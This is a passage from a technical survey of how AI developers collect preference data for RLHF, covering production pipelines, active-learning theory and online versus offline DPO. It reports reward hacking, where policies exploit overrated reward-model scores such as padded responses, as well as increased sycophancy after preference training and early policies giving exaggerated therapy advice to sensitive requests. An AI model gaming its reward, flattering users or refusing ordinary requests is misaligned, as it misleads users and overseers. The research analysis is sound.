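Anthropic introduced these rounds because its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. A policy trained to score well produces many high-scoring responses, so comparing its outputs supplies the missing examples. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which Anthropic partly offset by deploying several versions at once.

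The responses became harder to tell apart as they improved. A reward model trained on all the data predicted 74% of the workers' choices in the first stage, 70% in the second and 67% in the last.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the weekly data to earlier ones, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, Anthropic trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that the later data were more useful, but the test does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the second policy's data came from the best-of-16 stage and the crowdworkers had probably become better at the job.

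Anthropic steered some of its data much more directly through red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They chose the more harmful of two responses, so each conversation moved further towards the model's weaknesses. This exposed many failures, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to someone who kept making harmful requests. Early policies learned to respond to anything sensitive with the same exaggerated answer, such as advice to seek therapy. Anthropic blamed its data collection method. It partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that other teams ask workers to choose the better response instead.

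### How Meta steered its batches

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare pairs of responses instead of producing long rankings, mainly because it wanted more varied prompts. Annotators wrote a new prompt, read two responses and picked one. To make the responses differ, Meta took them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Annotators also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly better.

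Meta collected new labels every week. *Llama 2* gives the same reason for this as Anthropic did for its rounds: as the chat model improved, its responses changed, and a reward model trained only on older responses could quickly lose accuracy. Meta therefore gathered comparisons on the latest chat model before training the next one.

Meta did not rely only on such data, however. It also had about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them on text written by people or by other models. The team used these to get started and planned to train on its own labels later. But Meta saw no harm from the public comparisons, so it kept some in the training mixture because they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit.

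The reward model learned little about close pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test, it agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they rated one response significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they rated the difference negligible, which is barely better than chance. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs that annotators had rated only slightly or marginally different. Anthropic had also dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences.

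This filtering happens after people have compared the responses, whereas selecting queries by information gain is meant to avoid such pairs in advance. It also removes evidence that two responses are about equally good, which could be useful if a reward model exaggerates the difference between them.

Meta came closest to adaptive elicitation in its choice of prompts. After each round of Llama 3 training, the team examined the results and asked annotators for more complex prompts in areas where the model was weak. But the tasks that the policy does badly may not be the ones on which the reward model is uncertain. For example, a reward model can easily recognise a wrong answer to a sum that the policy cannot do.

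Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. A reward model can still learn what people like from old comparisons, while for DPO the team wanted responses close to what the current policy would write.

### Open pipelines with AI judges

The best-documented recent pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. They use AI feedback instead of human labels and train the policy with DPO, so there is no separate reward model whose uncertainty the team could measure.

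*Tulu 3* (2024) adapted a method from UltraFeedback, an earlier dataset. For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool and had each write a response. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random choice from those with lower averages became the rejected one. This produced about 271,000 pairs for the smaller model and 334,000 for the larger. In the only subset labelled on-policy, which held 19,444 pairs, one response came from the model Ai2 was about to train and the other from a different model.

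Unlike in active learning, the judge rates every response before the program forms a pair, which is practical because AI labels are cheap. The program also chooses pairs partly at random.

A year later, Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reported that using this method with a better judge and newer models produced data no better than the previous generation's. The researchers suspected that nearly all the new models were too good, which left little difference between the preferred and rejected responses. To make the rejected responses worse, they always included weaker models among those that answered and always rejected the lowest-scoring response.

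Ai2 also built pairs without using a judge or otherwise checking which response was better. Qwen3 32B, a fairly large model, wrote the preferred response, and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. This approach is called delta learning because it relies more on the difference between the two responses than on the quality of either. Further training Ai2's reasoning model to imitate the large model's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to the small model's made it better.

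The researchers compared the methods by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset and averaging its scores on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Previous generation's data | 55.5 |
| New judge and models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model preferred to small model, no judge | 57.6 |
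| Judged pairs and large-small pairs together | 60.4 |

Combining large-small pairs with judged pairs worked best, but about two thirds of the advantage over large-small pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The released non-reasoning model used 125,000 large-small pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

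This method, unlike selection by uncertainty, uses pairs whose outcome the developers could predict without asking anyone. The same pair can suit both methods, because a model may have much to learn from a difference that is obvious to its developers. But a pair built this way also reflects every other difference between the two models. For example, the large model's responses were often much longer. To keep the policy from learning to be wordy, Ai2 removed chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens (word pieces).

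Other differences are harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that Olmo 3 sided with users more than twice as often after preference training in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of the truth. Training only on large-small pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on judged pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined the biases that come from using one pair of models throughout. It used responses from several models of each strength, so that a policy could not learn the preference merely from surface features that distinguish one model from another.

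Developers can also change the question or the answer to create a pair in which they know which response is better. For some of Tülu 3's data, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, so that a response to the new version would break the original instruction. Another dataset, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses to train a reward model, pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs. Its creators removed giveaways such as comments that mention the error.

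### Random samples and handmade mixtures

Teams that do not score individual queries may still closely control the mix of queries in a batch. Ai2 tested whether this was worthwhile, starting with 100,000 prompts sampled almost evenly from its sources, which it called a strong baseline. The researchers then removed or added whole categories, such as mathematics or safety, to see how each affected the trained model. They used the results and their own intuition to design nine mixtures by hand, and reported that these did better than the random sample.

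Even the baseline was not wholly random, because the team had capped prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of the total. *Olmo 3* justifies the cap by joking that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

Intuition was sometimes wrong; for instance, adding more programming prompts made the model worse at programming. Ai2 also found, with Tülu 3, that pairs designed to teach mathematics and programming improved neither skill, while pairs designed to teach precise instruction-following worked. The researchers learned this only by training a model on each mixture.

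These trials are closer to the decision analysts' value of information than an uncertainty score is, in that they measure how much the data improve the final result. But they do so for tens of thousands of pairs at once, after a judge has labelled them, so they can show that a batch needs fewer programming prompts but not which of those prompts are worth labelling.

The trials also changed how much data Ai2 used. With Tülu 3, performance rose as the team added pairs with new prompts. Making more pairs from the same 64,000 prompts, up to 383,000 in total, did not help on average and slightly lowered some scores. With Olmo 3's large-small pairs, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic puzzle benchmark stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Ai2 therefore tuned dataset size like any other training setting. A method that saves labels is less attractive to a team that already has more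 pairs than it can use.

Human-labelled data involve similar choices. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used stratified sampling, which divides prompts into groups and draws from each. The researchers grouped programming and multilingual prompts by language, and WildChat prompts by topic and complexity. They paired responses from different models, using 17 models in all, and had three to five people judge each pair. They then kept only the three judgments that agreed most. This produces cleaner labels, but it overstates how much people agreed and may hide pairs on which reasonable people differ.

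Some draws in these pipelines are random, such as which four models answer a Tülu 3 prompt. But "random" describes the resulting data poorly, because people chose the prompts and models in the pool, set their proportions, and decided which labelled pairs to throw away.

Ai2 used a model's current performance to select prompts for the later stage of training, where programs check many of the answers and no preference labels are needed. For its smaller reasoning model, the team generated eight answers to each prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This rule resembles an acquisition function, except that it selects prompts for training the policy rather than queries for a judge.

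### Searching where the reward model fails

The exception is Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of 40 million comparisons. The team kept 26 million of them to train a series of reward models. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so the labelling budget went into checking existing preferences. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, the team used the reward model's errors to find pairs to check.

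The researchers began with a set of pairs that people had carefully verified. In each round, they tested the latest reward model on the verified pairs and noted p, the probability it gave to the response that people preferred. For each verified pair, they then retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

number retrieved = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

number retrieved = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

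The program retrieved one similar pair if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.9, four if the probability was 0.6, and eight if the model was wrong. It judged similarity using the conversation and a description that covered the task and what a good answer should do. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, guided by verified examples in their prompts.

Liu and colleagues relied on errors that human labels had already revealed in similar pairs, rather than on the model's own predictions about an unlabelled pair. Their method can therefore find areas where the reward model is confident but wrong, which an ensemble would miss if all its members made the same mistake. However, it cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. At a probability of 0.55, the formula retrieves four more pairs in either case.

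The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and used no human labels. If the best reward model gave a pair's existing label a probability above 0.5, the researchers kept the pair without checking it. Otherwise they sent it to the language models. This saved a great deal of labelling, but could miss a wrong label if the reward model made the same mistake. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs.

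Careful checking helped. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the first reward model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. In a smaller test of a single round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Showing the language models similar verified examples added 0.9 points to their result. Annotators who read only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI tools improved it by 3.2.

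The single-round test used a random sample of unchecked pairs for every method, so it measured the benefit of better labels but did not test whether pairs found by searching for errors were more useful than random ones.

Reusing public comparisons remains common. In November 2026, *RightDiff* drew its training data from four public collections, including an earlier Skywork dataset, and discarded pairs where an AI teacher disagreed with the existing label. By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a research pipeline, calculates uncertainty before choosing which two responses to label.

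### What the leading companies disclose

Much less is public about the strongest commercial models. Lambert, writing in September 2026, calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. By then, not even an open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The HelpSteer datasets were the largest recent releases of human preferences.

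Companies collect some preference data openly from users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two responses and asked which they prefer, and many products have buttons for rating a single answer. Lambert notes that, depending on the product, this feedback may go into training or may only help the company compare its models. An outsider who sees two responses also cannot tell whether the company picked that conversation at random, because it was testing a new model, or because a reward model's scores were uncertain.

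Lambert describes commercial contracts in which vendors deliver data weekly and label outputs from the buyer's own models, which suggests that batched collection continued after Llama 3. He does not say how buyers choose the pairs within a batch, so it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now ranks candidate comparisons by uncertainty.

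## When does random sampling waste labels?

The production teams mostly labelled comparisons without estimating how informative each one would be for the reward model. How many labels this wasted depends on how much less informative an average comparison is than the best one they could have picked. For a simple reward model, a short calculation gives this difference.

### The information in one comparison

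Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the robots:

reward(response) = w · φ(response)

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the response and its prompt, and w is the list of weights the learner must estimate. In a language model, φ can be the numbers the network produces just before its output layer. Let z be φ for response A minus φ for response B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that a person prefers A as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · z)).

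An answer teaches the learner something only if it moves the weights. If the person prefers A, which happens with probability p, the slope of the loss is −(1 − p)z. If the person prefers B, the slope is pz. Multiplying each slope by itself and averaging over the two answers gives a factor of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p):

information = p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a square table of every entry of z multiplied by every entry of z. Statisticians call the whole expression the Fisher information. It adds up across comparisons, and with many labels, the inverse of the total describes how uncertain the weights still are.

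When the two rewards are equal, p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. When they differ by 4, A wins 98% of the time and p(1 − p) is about 0.018, so a pair with the same feature difference gives the learner about one-fourteenth as much information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

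For example, suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, each with a weight of 2. In a trade-off pair, response A is one point more accurate and one point less brief than response B, so their rewards are equal. In a one-sided pair, A is one point better on both features, so its reward is 4 points higher. The feature differences are equally large in both pairs, but the trade-off pair is 14 times as informative.

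Often, though, two rewards are close because the responses are nearly alike. This is always so when there is only one feature. With a weight of 1, the information is p(1 − p)z²:

| Difference in the feature, and in reward | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.283 |

The most informative pair here, which A wins 92% of the time, gives about 44 times as much information as the near-tie in the top row. Two identical responses give no information, even though they maximize p(1 − p).

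Careless labellers also make near-ties less useful. A common way to model them, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), is to multiply the reward gap by a reliability β before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. The information is then also multiplied by β². With β at 0.5, a tie gives 0.063 and a gap of 4 gives 0.026, so the tie is 2.4 times as informative, down from 14 times when β is 1. The formula also doesn't account for bias. If people who see no real difference tend to pick the longer response, labelling many near-ties will teach the reward model to favour length.

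### D-optimal design

Comparisons that each score highly can still make a poor set. A collector who labelled 100 trade-off pairs would learn the difference between the weights of accuracy and brevity but not the size of either, because weights of 2 and 2 would predict the same answers for these pairs as weights of 10 and 10.

D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planning experiments, avoids this by choosing the set of comparisons with the largest value of

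determinant of the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over the set

With two weights, the learner's uncertainty forms an ellipse, and a larger determinant means a smaller ellipse. With 100 trade-off pairs, the determinant is zero and the ellipse is infinitely long in one direction. Replacing one of them with a one-sided pair raises the determinant to 1.7, and replacing 50 raises it to 44, the highest possible with these two kinds. The best design uses one-sided pairs for half its labels, even though each is 14 times less informative than a trade-off pair, because trade-off pairs give no information about one direction.

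The collector needs the weights to calculate p, but the labels are collected to estimate those weights. Statisticians therefore call such a design only locally optimal, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains. In practice, the learner uses its current estimate of the weights and updates the design after each batch. Some methods leave out p(1 − p), so the collector can fix the whole design before anyone answers.

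Checking every possible set would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues measured how fast the determinant would fall if each candidate pair had slightly less weight, and took the pairs with the largest effect. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using labels from other reward models. D-optimal design produced better and more stable reward models than predictive entropy or a batch version of BALD, and it worked best in small batches.

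### What happens to rare features

Random sampling gives each feature labels in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose a feature, such as whether an answer warns about dangerous combinations of medicines, matters in 1% of prompts. Of 10,000 random comparisons, only about 100 will use prompts where it matters. If the two responses differ on the feature in only a fifth of those, about 20 useful comparisons remain.

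If a feature matters in only 1% of prompts, a random sample of 10,000 comparisons will include about 100 that help estimate its weight. If those 100 are near-tied and differ by one point on the feature, the standard error of the weight is about 0.2. Under the same conditions, a feature that matters in every prompt would have a standard error of 0.02. Estimating the rare feature's weight that precisely would take 10,000 comparisons that involve the feature, or a million random ones.

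Whether random sampling wastes labels depends on the collector's aim. Suppose one feature matters only in the rare 1% of prompts and another only in the remaining 99%, and the squared error for each is inversely proportional to its number of labels. To minimise the average error over all prompts, the collector should use about 9% of the labels on the rare prompts. Random sampling uses 1%, so it needs 1.7 times as many labels to reach the same average error. To minimise the larger of the two errors, the collector should split the labels evenly, and random sampling needs 50 times as many labels to match that result.

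A team that knows which prompts are rare can get enough of them by drawing a set number from each category, without measuring uncertainty. Selection by a formula is more useful when nobody has identified the rare categories.

### An example in which random prompts fail

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about the problem of rare prompts. They judge a policy on its worst prompt, by the gap between the reward of the best available response and the reward of the response the policy chooses.

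Their example has N prompts, each with two responses described by two features. The true weights on these features are α × (1/2, √3/2). The feature difference between the responses (first minus second) is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The first response is always better by α/2.

The collector draws T prompts at random, where T is much smaller than N, and will probably miss the odd prompt. All the labels then concern the first feature. If the first response is preferred in all of them, the best-fitting weights of length α are (α, 0), which ignore the second feature. On the odd prompt, these weights give the first response a score α/2 below the other, so the policy picks the worse response and loses α/2. When α is 2 log(N − 1), the probability of this loss is at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98% with a million prompts and 10,000 labels.

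The loss on the odd prompt is then about 13.8, but the policy is right about the other 999,999 prompts, so its average loss is about 0.00001. The example also depends on labellers making only one mistake in a million comparisons. It proves that random sampling can fail badly on a rare prompt, but not how often this happens with real data.

Das and colleagues' own algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and pair with the highest value of

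uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is the information collected so far plus a small constant. In the example, APO would ask about the odd prompt by its second query, because no other prompt tests the second feature. They proved that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in line with

d √(κ / T)

where d is the number of features and κ is the largest possible value of 1 / (p(1 − p)). This leaves out logarithms, constants and a factor for the size of the weights. Quadrupling the labels halves the bound.

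The guarantee assumes that the features are known and fixed, the reward is linear in them, and people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. It is also weak when some comparisons are very one-sided. If no gap can exceed 4, κ is 57, but in the example with a million prompts, κ would be about a trillion, and the bound would be uninformative until the labels far outnumbered the prompts. APO would find the odd prompt in that example, but the guarantee does not prove that it beats random sampling.

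Das and colleagues ran their experiments with a faster version that leaves p(1 − p) out of H. This version doesn't use people's answers, so it could choose every comparison in advance. The experiments therefore test the benefit of covering the features well rather than of adapting to the labels.

In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from a pool of 5,000 comparisons labelled by a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on the 5% of the pool that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. When APO chose 10% of the pool, a policy trained with the resulting reward model beat a policy trained with the best reward model from random sampling in 60% of cases.

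APO also won 60% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue data, but the researchers built the training pool in a way that favoured it. In that pool, 56% of pairs had a reward gap between −1 and 1, compared with about 43% of the available pairs. They acknowledged that random sampling was more likely to do harm in such a pool.

### Finding the pairs whose winner is in doubt

APO and D-optimal design select queries to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that this can use labels on pairs where the better response is already clear. They want the reward model to predict the better response in every pair, which requires knowing only the sign of each reward gap.

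Their method calculates a confidence interval for each gap. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the learner already knows which response is better, however wide the interval is. Otherwise the method measures how much the interval must shrink before it no longer includes zero:

remaining uncertainty = confidence width − |estimated gap|

It then asks about the pair with the highest result. The three pairs below show how this differs from other rules.

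| Estimated gap | Confidence width | Remaining uncertainty | Which rule picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | ±3.0 | −0.5 | APO and D-optimal design |
| 0.4 | ±0.9 | 0.5 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 0.1 | ±0.2 | 0.1 | Uncertainty sampling, which picks the estimate closest to a tie |

The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with its own feature, and the gap is 0.1 for one pair and 1 for the rest. APO spreads its queries almost evenly, so it keeps querying the easy pairs until it has found the winner of the hard one. Zhao and Jun's rule stops querying a pair once the winner is clear. Ignoring constants and logarithms, APO needs about 10,000 labels and their rule about 200.

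Zhao and Jun proved a more general guarantee for a different, more complicated algorithm, whose label count depends on how hard the pairs are. At the end, that algorithm has all its chosen comparisons labelled again, because its confidence formula is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choices. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that many papers in this field likewise offer one algorithm for analysis and another for practical use.

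They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's data. They kept a Gemma 2 language model frozen, trained only a linear layer on its features, and chose comparisons in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their rule consistently led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random sampling, D-optimal design, APO and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and came close to their rule by the end.

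They also had the reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. Their rule beat every alternative on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In a further test with 100 artificial pairs, uncertainty sampling did much worse than random sampling because it concentrated on near-ties. Forty of the pairs were close, and all of these differed in the same few features. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting them, so the labels gave little information about the other features, and predictions remained uncertain for many of the 60 easy pairs.

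### The case for random sampling

Random sampling wastes little when people often disagree. If two people each independently prefer the first response with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average value of p(1 − p) is half the disagreement rate. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed 27% of the time, which gives an average of about 0.135, compared with 0.25 for an exact tie. A rule that always chose exact ties would therefore make each label worth only about 1.9 random ones, unless it also chose pairs with larger or rarer feature differences. If people disagreed only 5% of the time, a label on a tie would be worth ten random ones.

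*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proved a similar result for logistic regression, which is the same model as Bradley-Terry with a linear reward. With enough labels, random sampling needs between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error) times as many labels as uncertainty sampling, where "error" is the error rate of the best possible model. That is 5 to 10 times as many at 5% error, but at most 1.7 times as many at 30%. Results on 21 real datasets followed the same pattern, and random sampling needed at least three times as many labels where the error was below 10%.

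This may help explain APO's large saving on film reviews, where a program supplied the labels, so there was no human disagreement. However, Mussmann and Liang assume that examples near a tie vary as much in their other features as the rest do, so their result leaves out any benefit from covering rare features.

Random sampling also covers differences that nobody has thought to measure, and it does not depend on the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty. If a model is confidently wrong about some kind of prompt, a rule that selects queries by the model's uncertainty may never choose that kind, whereas random sampling eventually will. Mussmann and Liang's version of uncertainty sampling keeps a fixed share of random queries so that every feature gets some data.

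Random comparisons are also the simplest data for checking a reward model. With 1,000 of them, a team can estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within about 3 percentage points. On a set chosen for near-ties, even a perfect model would score little better than 50%. A team that selects its training data by uncertainty should therefore still label some random comparisons for validation.

Finally, pretraining may already have taught a language model most of the features that matter. If rudeness looks much the same in legal and medical prompts, labels from the legal prompts also help with the medical ones, which then need fewer labels of their own. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives strong pretraining and the broad coverage of random samples as reasons why random selection does well. It also found that selecting by uncertainty made each round take about 20 times as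 long. But good pretrained features can also help selection. Shen and colleagues suspect that D-optimal design worked in their tests because the features were already close to linear in the reward.

### Where the theory stops applying

The calculations treat the features as fixed. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the weights. A pair that looked informative before an update may be less informative afterwards. Zhao and Jun froze their features to keep such changes from affecting their comparison of selection rules. Shen and colleagues also froze the language model, but they trained a small network on top of it and calculated the design from that network's last hidden layer. They retrained the network after every batch, which changed the features, and D-optimal design still did well.

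Deep models also have many features. The last layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters typically produces 4,096. With 65,000 labels and κ at its minimum of 4, d √(κ / T) is about 32, far larger than the reward gaps it is supposed to limit. APO's guarantee would therefore be of no practical use, although the algorithm might still work.

The formula for information is only a local approximation when the reward is not linear. Liu, Shi and Sun write that researchers have not fully studied its accuracy for deep reward models. If no setting of the weights can express what people want, the best-fitting weights depend on which comparisons the collector chose, so selection can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Mussmann and Liang ruled this out by assuming that their model was correct near a tie. The theory also usually assumes a single reward behind all the answers,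 but different labellers may want different things.

All these methods also choose from a fixed pool of prompts and responses, so even a perfect selection contains no comparisons of the new kinds of response that a policy produces as it trains.

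## Why does feedback on the current model's outputs help?

Training changes what a policy writes, so a reward model fitted to earlier outputs soon has to score responses unlike those it learned from. This mismatch, called distribution shift, does particular damage in RLHF because training makes high-scoring responses more common, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The policy therefore moves towards the reward model's overestimates. If a team then collects comparisons on the policy's new outputs, many of those comparisons will include overrated responses.

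### A small example

Suppose a model gives short responses, thorough responses, and long responses padded with repetition, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1 respectively. At first only 1% of responses are padded, so if a team labels 200 random pairs, about four will compare a padded response with another kind. So the reward model's score for padded responses depends mostly on the other pairs, in which the longer response usually won. Suppose that score is 3.

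The team then trains the policy with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that does best under that penalty has a simple form:

new share ∝ starting share × e^(score / β)

With β at 0.5, a score of 1 multiplies a response's weight by 7.4, and a score of 3 multiplies it by 403.

| Response | True reward | Share at the start | First score | Share after training | Share after a second round |
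|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 70% | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| Thorough | 1 | 29% | 1 | 31% | 75% |
| Padded | −1 | 1% | 3 | 59% | 0.05% |

According to the reward model, the average response has improved from 0.32 to 2.07. Its true reward has fallen from 0.28 to −0.28.

For the second round, the team labels 200 pairs from the new policy. About 97 of them compare a padded response with an unpadded one. The reward model predicts that the padded response will win about 87 of these, but it wins only about 15. When the team refits the reward model, the score for padding falls to about −1. Training again from the starting model then almost eliminates padding and raises the average true reward to 0.75. If the team had instead labelled another 200 pairs from the starting model, only about four of them would have compared a padded response with an unpadded one.

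Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, which played endless rallies when all the labels came from the start of training, had the same problem.

### New outputs and new judgments

During training, a team can collect new outputs from the model and new judgments of those outputs. Ordinary RLHF always uses new outputs, but its reward model may be trained only on old judgments. DPO on a fixed dataset uses neither new outputs nor new judgments. In the example, training on new outputs with an old reward model caused the problem, and new judgments corrected it. Researchers often call a method "online" if it uses new outputs, even when nobody supplies new judgments.

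Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, extended DPO with feedback on the current policy's responses. At each training step, their program sampled two responses from the policy, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, and used a large version to judge which was better. It ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and averaged the results, since an AI judge may favour whichever comes first. It then updated the policy.

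Human raters compared the resulting policies with ones trained by ordinary DPO on existing datasets.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On TL;DR, offline DPO improved at first, but its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. The online version kept improving. It also wrote longer summaries, which raters often like, but its summaries scored higher than the others at any given length.

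However, offline DPO learned from human labels, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2's, and the result depended heavily on the quality of the AI judge. On TL;DR, as evaluated by another AI model, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large judge, 47% with a smaller one, and 36% with a judge the same size as the policy. New labels from a weak AI judge were therefore no better than the older human labels.

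In another test, Guo and colleagues trained a policy on its own new outputs, but had a reward model judge them. They had fitted this reward model beforehand to labels from the large PaLM 2 model and didn't update it. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with a policy that received live judgments from PaLM 2 itself. Distribution shift is a likely reason, though the reward model may also have been a worse judge than PaLM 2 on outputs like those it was trained on.

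The policy's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 steps, which took about 256,000 comparisons. Having people judge these live would cost about $333,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human label. Even a strong AI judge can cost too much to use at every step. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. It treats the performance reached by training on Opus's scores throughout as an upper limit, because that method would be impractical in ordinary training. In its cheaper method, Haiku does the scoring with the help of written comments from Opus.

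### New outputs without new labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of new outputs alone. A model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs in four existing datasets in place of people. In the offline runs, a smaller policy learned directly from these labels. In the online runs, a preference model trained on the same labels judged new pairs that the policy wrote during training. Both kinds of run used IPO, a close relative of DPO, and neither received further labels from the 11-billion-parameter model.

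A policy can look better just because it has had more training, so Tang and colleagues compared policies that had drifted equally far from the starting model. The online policies generally did better at a given distance, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The gap was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

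Both kinds of policy eventually got worse as training continued. The preference model also became less accurate on the online policy's outputs as that policy drifted, as in the example with padded responses, but new outputs still helped.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, including that the online policy learned from a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy, which fits with the use of weekly rounds in production.

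Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the 11-billion-parameter model label pairs of responses written by the finished online policy, but offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. The starting model rarely writes responses like the finished policy's, so comparing two of the finished policy's responses gives little information about how to improve the starting model's own.

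Offline policies ranked the original pairs correctly 60–70% of the time, while online policies did no better than chance. The online policies still wrote better responses, so a weaker ability to tell good responses from bad doesn't explain why the offline policies did worse. The gap also remained on most tasks when the researchers trained policies just to imitate the preferred response, and it narrowed only slowly as they increased policy size.

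Tang and colleagues concluded that training on the policy's own outputs was itself important. This is puzzling because the preference model's only information about the preferences came from the same labels used to train the offline policy.

### Why a separate reward model can help

Sampling from the policy creates no new information about what people want, so it is puzzling that doing so helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum for each.

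In practice, they still found a gap. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using online and offline DPO with the same settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. They trained the reward model from the same starting language model and on the same comparisons as offline DPO. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the data.

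Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to do it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning, or DPO on new samples, then only has to search policies that are best for some fairly simple reward model, while offline DPO has to search a much larger set using the same data.

If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. An online round added only about one percentage point to the win rate. They also scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. Judging a summary this way requires the reference, and a model that has the reference can simply output it. The online round brought no improvement in this case.

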